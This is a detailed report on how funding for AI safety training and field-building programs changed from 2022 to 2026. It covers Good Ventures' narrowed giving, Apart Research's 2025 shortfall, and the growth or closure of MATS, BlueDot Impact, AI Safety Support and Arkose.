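| SPARC | $180,000 exit grant, August 2024 | $120,000 from quant sponsors | Camp for about 30 students |
| FABRIC | $582,000 exit grant, 2024 | Carina Initiatives | Two camps scheduled |
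| CFAR | $375,000 for general support, 2020 | $150,000 from SFF, $166,000 from a private donor | Two workshops planned |

### Attention, conviction and reputation

Moskovitz answered questions about the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that every cause brought burdens besides money, such as stress or the use of his energy and political influence, and that he was less willing to bear them when he lacked conviction. Good Ventures had therefore looked for areas where its conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. He gave insect welfare as an example. He had thought about it for a long time without being persuaded, and preferred to leave it to a donor who felt strongly about it.

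His objection to the rationality community was more personal. He thought it welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they held at least one unusual view that was correct, and he no longer wanted to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He had first tried to avoid only the grants likely to cause problems, but couldn't tell in advance which ones those were. In the end he preferred to stop funding the whole area, even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm.

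Habryka gave a less flattering explanation. He suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that Tuna and Moskovitz didn't value these areas and that Open Philanthropy had no time to change their minds. He also guessed that they had strong views about anything that might damage their reputation or seem weird. Moskovitz at first said the second guess was basically right, and added that such things hurt the whole effective altruism movement as well as him. He later withdrew his agreement because readers had concluded that he cared only about public relations. Habryka then said that he, too, had meant more than public relations.

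Moskovitz found the costs hard to avoid. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Moskovitz said that many people in the city held him responsible, although the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin. A public statement helped only a little. He therefore doubted that giving money to an independent organisation and letting it choose the grants would protect him.

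Disagreement remained over how the policy worked. Habryka thought it was closer to a blacklist of certain methods and associations than to a shorter list of priorities. His organisation, Lightcone, could not get a grant even though it works on AI safety, which was still one of Good Ventures' priorities. Habryka was not a neutral observer, because he had lost money through the decision. But Moskovitz partly accepted the description when he said he had needed to act in "broad strokes". Non-Trivial's case also supports Habryka's view. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the program met their bar, but it was still ineligible because of the kind of work it did.

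The explanations fit the rationality programs much better than the school ones. Moskovitz commented mostly on rationalists, digital minds and animals, and he doesn't seem to have explained what was wrong with outreach to teenagers. SPARC and ESPR had close ties to the rationality community, which could explain their loss of funding, but Non-Trivial's ties were looser. Critics can easily attack a program that introduces minors to unusual ideas about the end of the world, so concern for reputation is a plausible reason, though only a guess.

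Berger, of Open Philanthropy, corrected some claims about the change, pointing out that staff had always needed approval for their grants, so they had lost some freedom but had never had complete control. Habryka predicted that staff would no longer be able to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, which he called a huge shift. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but thought "huge" was a matter of judgement.

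Some people were also unsure whether Open Philanthropy itself had abandoned these areas. An anonymous commenter had heard that its staff were told to stop working on them rather than look for another donor. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to funding them with a new partner and planned to do much more to find one. A member of its AI policy team later said, similarly, that Good Ventures had ruled out only some work with conservative policy groups, and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such groups to other funders. Habryka answered that those funders were comparatively small and that Good Ventures still provided about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The staff member denied this but gave no figure of his own.

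Whether another donor steps in matters more to a training program than which funders are technically closed to it. Other donors did step in for Non-Trivial and FABRIC, though it's unclear whether Open Philanthropy played any part in that.

### University groups

University AI safety groups lost some money at about the same time because of a separate decision by Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, which had been running a fellowship for student organisers since 2022. The team called the connection with Good Ventures indirect. Both wanted to concentrate on fewer things, but Good Ventures had not asked for this change and was not withdrawing from university groups.

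The team handed responsibility for funding effective altruism groups to CEA, which already advised them. It kept funding AI safety groups but, for applications after 31 December 2024, stopped paying undergraduates who organised them part-time. Groups could still claim expenses such as food, retreats and sometimes office space, and people who ran student programs full-time could still receive a salary. In January 2025 the team corrected its announcement, which had mistakenly left out that graduate students could also still receive stipends.

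Undergraduates in the United States who lost this funding had typically received $21 to $27 an hour. Someone who worked ten hours a week over a thirty-week academic year would have earned $6,300 to $8,100.

Open Philanthropy called the choice close. It believed that student groups were very effective at leading graduates into useful careers, and that stipends had real value. But few other student societies pay undergraduate organisers, and the team thought organisers who already had to explain unconventional ideas shouldn't also have to defend their pay. It judged the difference between what paid and unpaid organisers achieved to be substantive but not enormous.

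Habryka argued that if stipends were cost-effective, dropping them to look frugal would waste money, because Open Philanthropy would have to spend more elsewhere to do the same amount of good. He also thought dropping them put organisers in an awkward position. A club that teaches students to judge spending by its results would have to admit that it had set this principle aside because outsiders might find the spending strange.

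Others replied that his argument was circular. Open Philanthropy had counted the effect on a group's reputation among the results, and a group that exists to attract new people has good reason to care what they think of it. One commenter added that unpaid organisers may be more convincing when they ask other students to be altruistic.

Habryka also recalled that Open Philanthropy's staff used to rate university groups above most of their other grants. That rating is weak evidence about the value of stipends, because even in an extremely valuable group, paying the organisers adds little if most of them would do the work anyway. The decision depends on how many would not, which strengthens the objection about fairness. Another commenter pointed out that students who need a paid job can't afford to volunteer, and that organising a group often helps people get their first job in the field, so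 ending stipends would favour students with money. The commenter suggested keeping stipends for students in financial need and paying no more than other campus jobs. This would probably have saved much of the money and avoided most of the embarrassment, although somebody would have had to check who qualified.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its university program and handed funding for most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that supports newcomers to the field. It repeated that it had not changed its mind about the value of student groups. It had wanted for some time to move its small grants to organisations that could help organisers more actively, and had only then found a suitable one for AI safety.

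The groups still seem to have had support after the transfer. Kairos, then a fast-growing program operator, offers them mentorship as well as money, and its autumn 2025 round had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. The undergraduates who had been paid for their time lost out most clearly.

### What Good Ventures reopened

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures had partly changed its mind and would again consider funding work on digital minds and on whether AI systems can have moral status. For the time being, it would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy didn't regard this as a huge change, because it was increasingly working with other donors and could often find money for projects that Good Ventures wouldn't support.

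The update covered two of Todd's four categories. It didn't mention high-school outreach or the rationality community, the two that contained training programs, and no later announcement seems to have reopened them.

In early 2026, Moskovitz gave $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the rationality category that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI had just raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million. The gift doesn't mean that Good Ventures had returned to the whole category, because MIRI isn't a training program and the announcement names Moskovitz rather than the foundation. But it was more than 60 times what SPARC spends in a year, so lack of money is an unlikely reason for not funding the camps.

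## Why did Apart Research come close to shutting down in 2025?

Open Philanthropy was still one of Apart Research's funders after Good Ventures narrowed its giving, but by June 2025 Apart had only a few weeks' money left. It asked the public for $954,800 to operate for another year. Co-founder Esben Kran blamed a refused grant, slow answers from funders and a budget based on earlier growth.

### From weekend hackathon to research paper

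Apart's training has three stages. It starts with research sprints, weekend hackathons that anyone can join from home or at a local site. The best teams go on to the Studio, a four-week accelerator where they turn their idea into a research proposal. Some then enter the Lab Fellowship, which lasts three to six months and provides computing, mentors and a project manager to help them produce a publishable paper. All of this is remote and part-time, so a mid-career engineer can try AI safety research without leaving their job.

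In its appeal on Manifund, Apart Research reported that it had run 42 hackathons with more than 3,500 participants over two and a half years, and had taken 105 people through the Lab. It also counted 22 peer-reviewed papers and 26 placements at more than 20 organisations. Two of the papers were chosen for oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, which placed them in the top 1.8 percent of accepted papers.

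These figures don't show how many participants would have entered the field without Apart. The appeal's best evidence on that point was the case of an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who attended a hackathon Apart held with METR, which evaluates AI models. He later joined METR's technical staff, which Apart attributed largely to the event, and worked on one of the two ICLR papers.

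### What the money would buy

Pay for eight full-time staff was $691,200, about 72 percent of the budget. Another $102,000 was for travel, meals and accommodation, mostly so that staff and fellows could present their work at conferences. Software, infrastructure and other direct program costs were $54,000. The remaining $107,600 was for overheads, including $47,600 for Ashgro, the charity that handled Apart's accounts and legal status.

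Apart could save little outside salaries. Cancelling all travel would have kept it open for only five or six more weeks. Apart therefore explained what it could preserve with less than the full amount of funding.

| Raised | Share of full budget | What Apart would keep |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 13% | Its name in the field and some automated tools; it would cut staff and all programs |
| $238,700 | 25% | Research and events for three months |
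| $477,400 | 50% | Research and events until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | 100% | Research and events into 2026 |

The three larger sums would all fund Apart at the same rate of spending, about $80,000 a month. Unlike AI Safety Camp, Apart didn't offer donors a plan to run a smaller team for a full year. A donor who doubted that Apart would raise the whole sum might have expected a gift to only delay the closure by a few weeks.

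Apart was trying to raise, within weeks, 40 percent more than the about $680,000 it had raised in the previous twelve months. Even if it had matched that total, the money would have lasted only eight and a half months.

### Kran's account of the shortfall

A donor who had given Apart about $300 the previous December asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether a major funder had pulled out, and why an organisation with eight staff had no reserve. Kran answered at length in the thread, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*

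He had been confident that LTFF would support Apart again, because Apart had achieved more with its last grant than it had promised. But LTFF was itself short of money and refused. According to Kran, the application was the second-highest rated of those its LTFF investigator handled, and the fund rejected it only because of its size.

Open Philanthropy had also given less than Kran hoped. He thought its staff had engaged little with Apart's applications over the years. Funders often told Apart about their doubts only after deciding, when it was too late to respond. Kran said the campaign was rushed mainly because funders answered late, which he considered normal in the field. When the donor posted the question, Apart had 21 days left to raise nearly a million dollars.

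Apart had expanded on the assumption that its funding would keep growing, as it had from 2022 to 2023 and again in 2024. Kran had also expected donors to give more as AI advanced and safety became more urgent. The increase didn't come in 2025, and he conceded that Apart might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer.

Kran said that the budget had grown by no more than 50 percent in a year. If the appeal reflects the new budget, the old one was at least $637,000, close to the $680,000 Apart had raised, so Apart could have saved little even before the expansion. If it had kept spending at the old level for the first six months of 2025, it would have saved up to $159,000, enough for three more months at the smaller size.

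### What is known from the funders

Neither LTFF nor Open Philanthropy seems to have explained its decision publicly, so both accounts come from Apart. Kran's explanation of the LTFF refusal is plausible because the fund had warned in December 2024 that its money was scarcer, and an average LTFF grant, about $38,000, would have covered two weeks of Apart's spending. The ranking is harder to interpret without knowing how many applications the investigator had or how good the others were.

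Kran denied that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn. He called its few small grants pivotal but couldn't work out why it hadn't supported Apart's growth. Open Philanthropy lists two earlier grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons. That was enough to help establish the sprints but would have paid for less than two months of the 2025 budget.

One reader guessed that Open Philanthropy was moving money away from people at the start of their careers. Kran thought that people in the field wrongly saw Apart as a program for undergraduates, when most sprint participants were graduate students or older and about 30 to 40 percent were mid-career technical professionals. He thought they also wrongly believed that Apart only ran hackathons, when its staff spent most of their hours on the Studio and the Lab. If grantmakers shared these views, they may have thought they were being asked to pay for expensive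 student events, though Kran did not say that any of them had told him so.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had been Apart's largest funder on record. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $294,000 for Apart's general support, 43 percent of everything Apart raised in the year before the appeal. The other funders Apart named for that year were Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant 8VuuKW2qgl* records an earlier grant of $59,000, made in early 2024 by ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander.

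SFF's money was useful but hard to predict. SFF held its 2024 round in the second half of the year, so another grant on the same schedule would have come too late for June. Its evaluators also change between rounds, though some return, and its system favours projects that excite at least one evaluator. The 2024 main track recommended Apart's entire grant, but none of that track's publicly named evaluators were named for it again in 2025.

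The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) doesn't list a grant to Apart either, although SFF gave away much more that year and supported other entry programs, including AI Safety Camp. It's unclear whether Apart applied. The announcement does list $53,000 for Seldon Labs, a company Kran was building at the time.

### Research grants that could not pay for training

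Apart could raise restricted money for research without much difficulty. Kran named OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foresight Institute, Schmidt Sciences and private companies among those willing to pay for specific projects, and called this funding generous and readily available. But to find and train people, Apart depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF. A few newer sources had appeared, but Kran thought they favoured organisations with close ties to wealthy donors, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Apart had little presence.

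A research funder can choose a topic it cares about, read the proposal and later check whether a paper came out. A company worried about cybersecurity can pay for a study of how well AI models hack even if it doesn't care whether the researchers stay in AI safety. The results of training are less certain. Most people who attend a hackathon will do no further work in the field, and the few who change careers may do so years later, at another organisation.

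Apart uses open hackathons partly to discover neglected research topics, so it can't always tell a funder in advance what the next team will study, which makes raising money harder. Its early papers were mostly about mechanistic interpretability, but it had since moved towards testing AI models and studying dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. Kran said that Apart could have raised money more easily by concentrating on the topics funders had asked for, but he thought this would do less good.

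Restricted grants could help pay only staff who worked on the funded project, not the people who organised the next hackathon. Sponsorship had similar limits. The cloud company Lambda gave research teams $5,000 of computing each, which made their projects cheaper to run but couldn't pay a program manager.

### What the campaign raised

The appeal started slowly. An early copy of Apart Research's fundraising page shows ten offers totalling $346, the largest of them $60, against a minimum of $10,000. Some of these donors had taken part in Apart's programs. The person who asked about the crisis on the forum had also attended a hackathon, which prompted their first donation. Participants evidently valued the programs, but at an average of about $35 per offer, Apart would have needed more than 27,000 donors to reach its full goal.

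The $115,000 from four regrantors was decisive. Manifund's record of regrants lists Apart's campaign fourth among the projects they supported in that cycle. Gavin Leech, who pledged $4,500, liked Apart's results and friendly culture, and considered its leaders technically competent. His one reservation was that support for Apart among established researchers seemed mixed. He also wondered whether showing the full target of about $1 million discouraged donors by making their gifts look small, though he appreciated the honesty.

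The regrantors' money alone fell just short of the lowest milestone, at which Apart had expected to cut all its programs. The money would have covered four salaries for about four months at the budgeted rate, with nothing left for other costs. Apart was still running all three stages five months later, so it must have had other income. It was collecting donations through its website, and its restricted research grants may have paid for some staff time.

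Kran's position changed during the campaign. The appeal listed him as a co-founder and adviser, not as part of the team. In a reply to Austin Chen of Manifund, who had supported the campaign, Apart Research said that Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive. His main task was to find a permanent successor while also building Seldon, which Apart described as a for-profit sister organisation. The staff planned to run sprints more often, add quarterly research workshops and change their project priorities.

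Apart presented this as a fresh start, and some of the changes may have been overdue. But a donor deciding in June would have been giving a year's budget to an organisation whose next leader was unknown. Kran didn't mention the succession when asked what caused the crisis, and there's no direct evidence that it cost Apart any money.

### A smaller organisation

When Apart Research asked for donations again in late 2025, it had about four full-time staff, half the number in its June budget. The reduction may have been smaller, since the June appeal listed only six key team members, one of them part-time. In the later request, Apart also described Kran as its previous chief executive.

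| | June 2025 appeal | Late 2025 request |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 8 budgeted | About 4 |
| Hackathon participants to date | More than 3,500 | More than 5,000 |
| Studio participants to date | 40 | 45 |
| Lab fellows to date | 105 | 105 |
| Placements to date | 26 | 30 |
| Stated cost of a hackathon | About $16,700 | About $12,500 |
| Stated cost of supporting a fellow | $5,000 | $5,000 |

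The hackathons grew despite the cuts. One held that autumn with BlueDot Impact had more than 1,000 participants, 15 local sites and over $20,000 in prizes from sponsors. Previous sprints had averaged about 83 people. An online event can add many participants without needing many more staff, especially when local groups manage their own sites.

The later stages seem to have suffered more. The Studio had taken 40 people between December 2024 and the June appeal, but only about five more by November. The reported number of fellows didn't change, but Apart may not have updated it, since at least one new team had entered the fellowship. In the request, Apart said it was working at capacity and couldn't support all the qualified people who applied. It had also missed a second paper at NeurIPS, another leading conference, for lack of capacity. So Apart was still finding people, which is the cheap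 part of its program, but had less room to train them, which is more expensive.

The new request had no million-dollar target or closing date. Donors could fund a place in the Studio for about $1,000, support a fellow for $5,000 or fund a hackathon for $12,500. Larger donors could pay for a communications specialist ($80,000), a research project manager ($90,000) or an engineer ($100,000). Hiring all three would have brought the staff to about seven, still below the June plan.

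The request also included more stories about individuals. Kran had said that Apart had used too few anecdotes and was surprised by how much they mattered to funders. The request described Philip Quirke, an IT professional with no AI experience who became a research lead, and Cameron Tice, who founded the safety research group Geodesic after an Apart hackathon.

Apart continued to run hackathons in 2026, including the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, which it organised with partners in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. AI Safety México reported that it ran simultaneous sites in Mérida and Guadalajara and included remote participants from the rest of the country. It accepted the extra work because a single venue would have excluded some of the people it wanted to reach. Events like this let Apart reach new places without hiring staff there, but they do little to fill the gap in its later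 stages.

### Which lessons would have helped?

Kran published seven lessons for other organisations. The most useful ones are about spending. Apart should not have assumed that funding would keep rising, that donors would respond to progress in AI, or that one successful grant would lead to another. Following this advice in mid-2024 would probably have meant hiring more slowly. That could have saved enough money for three months, which would have made the summer far less desperate. Apart might still have run short, because it would still have needed a new funder to replace LTFF.

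Apart could also have followed its funders' finances more closely, as Kran recommended. LTFF gave its public warning in December 2024, six months before the money ran out, so Apart could have started its campaign in the new year, before it needed donations to pay salaries. Kran called the late launch a minor point, but that is hard to accept because the appeal had only about three weeks left and four regrantors provided most of the known donations. A few more months would have given Apart time to approach similar donors.

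His advice on persuading donors would have worked more slowly. He wanted Apart to spend more time with funders in San Francisco and London, which might have let it answer Open Philanthropy's doubts before a decision. He estimated that publicising Apart's results more widely would take about six months to have an effect. Winning over donors from outside AI safety usually took two years, so Apart would have had to start looking for them in mid-2023, when its income was rising and it had less reason to do so.

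Kran thought the whole field had neglected fundraising. He believed Moskovitz's early support had made AI safety organisations complacent and too ready to close when Open Philanthropy turned them down, while charities in other fields employ whole teams to court donors for years. He also argued that a rejection is weak evidence of an idea's value, and pointed to the investors who turned down Airbnb and Amazon. But those rejections are famous because the companies succeeded, and investors also turned down many companies that failed.

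The list omits keeping a reserve, the remedy implied by the donor's original question. Six months of spending at Apart's older, smaller size would have been about $318,000, slightly more than SFF's 2024 grant. Few funders like their money to sit in a bank, and Apart would have had to turn away people it could have trained. With that reserve, however, Apart would have had half a year after LTFF's refusal to find another donor or shrink gradually.

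## Which programs grew, which shrank and which closed?

In 2025, MATS and BlueDot Impact received far more money than in 2024, while Apart lost about half its staff. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of both MATS and BlueDot Impact. At least two other organisations that helped people enter the field closed, AI Safety Support in 2023 and Arkose in 2025, and both named lack of money as a cause.

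The table follows twelve programs, with a dash for each missing figure.

| Program | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Main funder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 31 in summer | 60 in summer | about 153 | about 180 | 220 or more planned | Open Philanthropy | Grew |
| BlueDot Impact | 400 | 900 | 3,500 | — | — | Open Philanthropy | Grew |
| ARENA | — | — | — | — | — | Open Philanthropy | Received larger grants |
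| Kairos, including SPAR | — | — | — | 65 in one autumn round | — | — | Grew |
| Leaf | — | — | about 180 in summer | 367 in summer | — | Carina Initiatives | Grew |
| Non-Trivial | — | — | 132 | — | 125 | Open Philanthropy, then Carina Initiatives | Moved under Leaf's charity |
| SPARC | — | — | — | — | about 30 | Open Philanthropy, then trading firms | Still running |
| WhiteBox Research | — | — | 13 in first cohort | — | — | LTFF | Ran a second cohort |
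| AI Safety Camp | — | — | 159 | — | — | SFF and small donors | Survived on yearly appeals |
| Apart Research hackathons | — | — | — | about 1,500 from June to November | — | SFF in 2024 | Halved its staff |
| AI Safety Support | — | — | closed | closed | closed | SFF and FTX Future Fund | Closed in July 2023 |
| Arkose | — | — | 311 from December 2023 to June 2025 | see 2024 | closed | — | Closed in 2025 |

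These figures count different things. A MATS fellow works full time for ten weeks or more, an Apart participant takes part for a weekend, and Arkose's 311 people each had at least one call. The rows are therefore more useful for following one program over time than for comparing programs. The MATS figures for 2022 and 2023 each omit a winter cohort, so the summer cohorts are a better measure of MATS's growth.

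### MATS

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Known grants from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | $1.01M |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | $1.24M |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | $3.37M |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | $5.76M, shared with the next cohort |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 | — | $0.66M more, for research expenses |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | $20.0M during 2025, not tied to one cohort |
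| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | — |

MATS's *Summer 2022* describes that summer's cohort as the program's first at full scale. The program nearly doubled in size within a year, but MATS wanted it to grow more. In its review of the summer 2023 program, MATS said that limited funding had restricted the number of places. It accepted 69 of 461 applicants for a training phase, and 60 went on to do research. Its directors allocated places according to where they thought one more fellow would do the most good, so an experienced mentor who wanted four fellows might get all four before a newer mentor got one.

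The shortage at LTFF also affected MATS fellows who wanted to stay on. MATS offered an extension of a few months and accepted 25 of 33 applicants that autumn. One of its main criteria was outside funding, typically from LTFF or Open Philanthropy, because MATS treated a grant as an independent check on a fellow's research. But the extension began in September 2023, when LTFF's funding bar was at its highest, so a fellow could be rated lower for failing to get a grant that LTFF would have made a year earlier.

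In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,641,368 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*. Open Philanthropy lists another $732,631 for the winter program, paid through AI Safety Support. The two amounts total 2.7 times the known grant for the summer, but the winter cohort had only three more fellows.

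Some of the money probably paid for closer supervision. MATS's *Winter 2024* describes a new team of research managers, who checked in with fellows every week and reported to their mentors. MATS reported that the extension that followed also grew, from 26 people to 36. Part of the money seems to have lasted until the next cohort, since BERI passed $1 million on to MATS in May and June 2024.

The number of MATS fellows rose sharply only in summer 2024. In May, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,381,609 for the next two cohorts through AI Safety Support, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. In June, it recommended another $3,382,029 for MATS Research, the program's new independent charity, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. Together, the grants come to about $34,000 for each of roughly 170 fellows. Also in June, Good Ventures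 announced its exits from other areas.

MATS expanded significantly in summer 2024 and offered its broadest choice of mentors to that point, according to *Matthew Farr*, its profile of a former fellow. The following winter, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to accept 80. In 2023 MATS had described mentors' time as its main limit. By late 2024 it had far more offers of mentoring than places, though it didn't consider all the mentor applicants equally good.

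The largest sums came in 2025. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations that year and $6.2 million in 2024. The 2024 figure leaves out money that went through AI Safety Support, including the May grant and another $709,567 in October, which Longterm Wiki records as paying for up to ten mentors and fellows to continue their research. Adding both brings the 2024 total to about $9.3 million, so the program's income slightly more than doubled in 2025.

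Late in 2025, Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but still asked for donations. MATS wanted to expand its winter and summer cohorts from 100 fellows to 120 each, add an autumn cohort and start a residency for senior researchers. Kidd said each extra fellow would cost $40,800, so adding 40 fellows a year across the two existing cohorts would cost about $1.6 million.

Much of this plan went ahead. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows, and MATS opened applications for its first autumn cohort as part of a move to three programs a year. It offered fellows $5,000 a month for autumn 2026 and $6,400 a month for the following winter. MATS had been rationing places three years earlier, but according to its *Founding & Field-Building*, which introduces a track for people starting new organisations, available money was now growing faster than the field's capacity to use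 it.

### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. A later version of its history gives a figure of more than 10,000 by 2026. If that is a running total, at least 5,200 people took its courses in 2025 and 2026. These figures include people who took courses on biosecurity instead of AI. An online course can grow faster than a fellowship because it needs facilitators, who are easier to find than established researchers.

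Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot grants in July 2023 and August 2024. The second was for £3,867,018 (about $5 million) over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists the grant as $2,468,511, with a note that the amount changed in February 2025.

BlueDot's earlier grant was reduced to almost exactly half its original amount, and Good Ventures lists a later grant of $25,649,888 over three years. The later grant probably replaced the second year of the earlier one. If so, BlueDot's annual support from Open Philanthropy rose from about $2.5 million to $8.5 million.

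The number of people BlueDot trained nearly quadrupled in 2024. Open Philanthropy's grant that August came too late to pay for all of that growth, so it seems to have funded an expansion of the courses that had already begun.

BlueDot could also show funders what happened to its students. BlueDot Impact reported in its *Case for support 2024-2026* (2024) that it had studied the later careers of people who took its course in January 2022. It also shared data on its students with organisations such as Anthropic and GovAI, a research group on AI governance, to help them find job candidates. A newer program has no graduates from two years ago to study, and may not yet know any employers.

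BlueDot reports raising $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. These sums closely match Open Philanthropy's two grants, so BlueDot probably had few other large donors in those years. It has raised $71 million in total, including about $41 million in other years, probably mostly in 2026. BlueDot planned to grow from 20 staff to 50 within twelve months.

It now also makes grants, and has awarded $12.6 million to people changing careers or starting projects. That is slightly more than LTFF paid out in the sixteen months before its 2023 shortage. A newcomer who might once have applied to LTFF can now take a course and apply for a grant at the same organisation.

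### ARENA, Kairos and other programs

The evidence for ARENA's growth comes from its grants. Open Philanthropy lists a $223,569 grant for the course through Conjecture, an AI company in London, and Longterm Wiki dates it to May 2023. ARENA's 2025 grant of about $1 million was more than four times as large, but it may have covered a longer period or more staff, so the course didn't necessarily take four times as many people.

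Conjecture also hosted part of MATS. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records $245,000 in April 2023 for London office space and operations. Both programs could therefore use an existing organisation's premises before they had grants large enough to run their own.

Kairos, which runs the part-time research program SPAR, grew partly by taking over work from Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy closed its university program, it chose Kairos to take over the work because of its strong team and its record of supporting student organisers. Open Philanthropy had already been funding many of the same groups. SPAR's growth is harder to judge without yearly figures.

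Open Philanthropy also funded many smaller programs. In 2025 it listed $2,344,072 for AI fellowships at ERA and $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in European technology policy. It also gave ML4Good £114,504 (about $140,000) for in-person bootcamps, and it lists $77,000 for research scholarships at AI Safety Argentina. The largest of these grants was less than a tenth of BlueDot's.

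Some AI companies run their own fellowships. Anthropic's doesn't need a grant from Open Philanthropy or SFF for its next cohort, but it depends on the company's priorities. These fellowships may compete with MATS for applicants and mentors, but the companies also support MATS. Anthropic's Alignment Science team was among the groups offering projects to MATS's summer 2026 fellows. MATS's donor list includes access to OpenAI's products worth $120,000 in 2026, and computing credits worth $100,000 from Google and $35,000 from Anthropic in the previous two years. The credits and product access make research cheaper, but MATS can't use them to pay for housing or staff.

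### How AI Safety Support closed

AI Safety Support helped people who wanted to work in the field but had no contacts there. It offered coaching, a newsletter, an online chat group and a widely used list of resources. It also provided fiscal sponsorship, which lets a small project receive donations through an established charity.

By July 2022, AI Safety Support had received $200,000 from SFF, $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. The FTX Future Fund, which provided nearly half of this money, collapsed four months later. AI Safety Support applied to LTFF and ran out of money while waiting for an answer.

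In the post *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, founder JJ Hepburn announced that the organisation would pause indefinitely. Hepburn wrote that lack of funding was only part of the reason and asked readers not to offer money. When a reader asked what else had gone wrong, Hepburn replied, "Yes, burnt out. Yes, lack of funds." By then, Hepburn didn't want to be in charge the next time the organisation needed money, even if someone funded the coming year in full.

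Another commenter thought lack of money was the entire cause, since people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. The two accounts are partly compatible, because months of waiting without pay could easily exhaust a founder. But Hepburn's account is first-hand, and it means that a late grant would not have saved the organisation unless someone else had been willing to run it.

A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that LTFF had delayed its decision because it was short of money. LTFF would already have rejected the application if the project had been below its normal bar. This would have been useful to know earlier, because a few weeks before, Hepburn had talked to a donor who could have funded AI Safety Support for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because LTFF still hadn't decided, and took this as a sign that LTFF had noticed some hidden problem.

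Hepburn thought a clear message from LTFF might have persuaded this donor to help both organisations. The donor might still have declined, and only Hepburn has described the conversation. Even so, LTFF could have told applicants in a sentence or two that it liked their projects but couldn't yet afford them. Hepburn thought this kind of communication mattered more than faster decisions.

Hepburn named EA Funds as a significant reason for closing that August, in a comment on its announcement about separating from Open Philanthropy. Hepburn added that they might one day find the courage to say more in public. Parikh, who had posted the announcement as calebp, apologised and invited Hepburn to send feedback privately.

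After Hepburn closed AI Safety Support's coaching and support service, the Australian charity of the same name continued to handle money for other projects. From November 2023 to October 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.8 million to it for MATS, far more than the organisation had ever received for its own work. The charity had also received MATS grants before the closure, including those that Open Philanthropy made for the third cohort. The grant records are therefore misleading, because the charity could handle millions of dollars for other projects and still be unable to pay its founder to coach newcomers.

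Hepburn then started Ashgro, which later handled Apart's accounts. One commenter hoped that AI Safety Quest, a grassroots group, would take over several of the old organisation's main duties.

### Arkose

Arkose was more certain why it closed. It tried to interest experienced machine learning professionals in safety research, mainly through one-to-one calls. It wasn't a course or a fellowship, but it served people who were too senior for most of those programs. It arranged 179 of its calls by emailing researchers who had published at three leading machine learning conferences.

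In 2025, Arkose announced that it was closing "due to a lack of funding". Over the previous year, it had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and to several minor ones. Most gave little or no feedback. With little money left, its staff decided to close rather than redesign the organisation around a guess at what funders wanted.

Arkose published feedback from 52 percent of its 311 participants. Of those who responded, 78 percent, or about 126 people, said that their first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. They answered straight after the call, before they could have changed jobs or published anything. A reader asked whether Arkose had tracked such outcomes, which would have been stronger evidence for a funder.

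Arkose could only speculate about why funders had refused. It suggested that they might have worried that clumsy outreach could put senior researchers off the subject for good, found the evidence too thin, or preferred programs with a longer record. Another commenter thought that Arkose had been doing a good job and that no other organisation filled its niche. Arkose closed for lack of funding, but it isn't clear whether the funders were short of money or unconvinced.

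### Pauses, mergers and lower pay

Other changes are harder to trace to money. Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, paused its Astra Fellowship. Kidd mentions that former MATS staff have since helped "(re)found" it but gives no reason for the pause. Constellation may have lacked funds, lost the people who ran the fellowship or decided to focus on other work.

In winter 2023–24, MATS lowered its fellows' pay from $40 an hour to $30, a change it attributed to feedback from former fellows. MATS had been short of money the summer before, and the lower rate would save about $4,000 per fellow over ten full-time weeks, or some $250,000 for the whole cohort. But the cut came just as MATS received much larger grants, which makes its explanation more believable.

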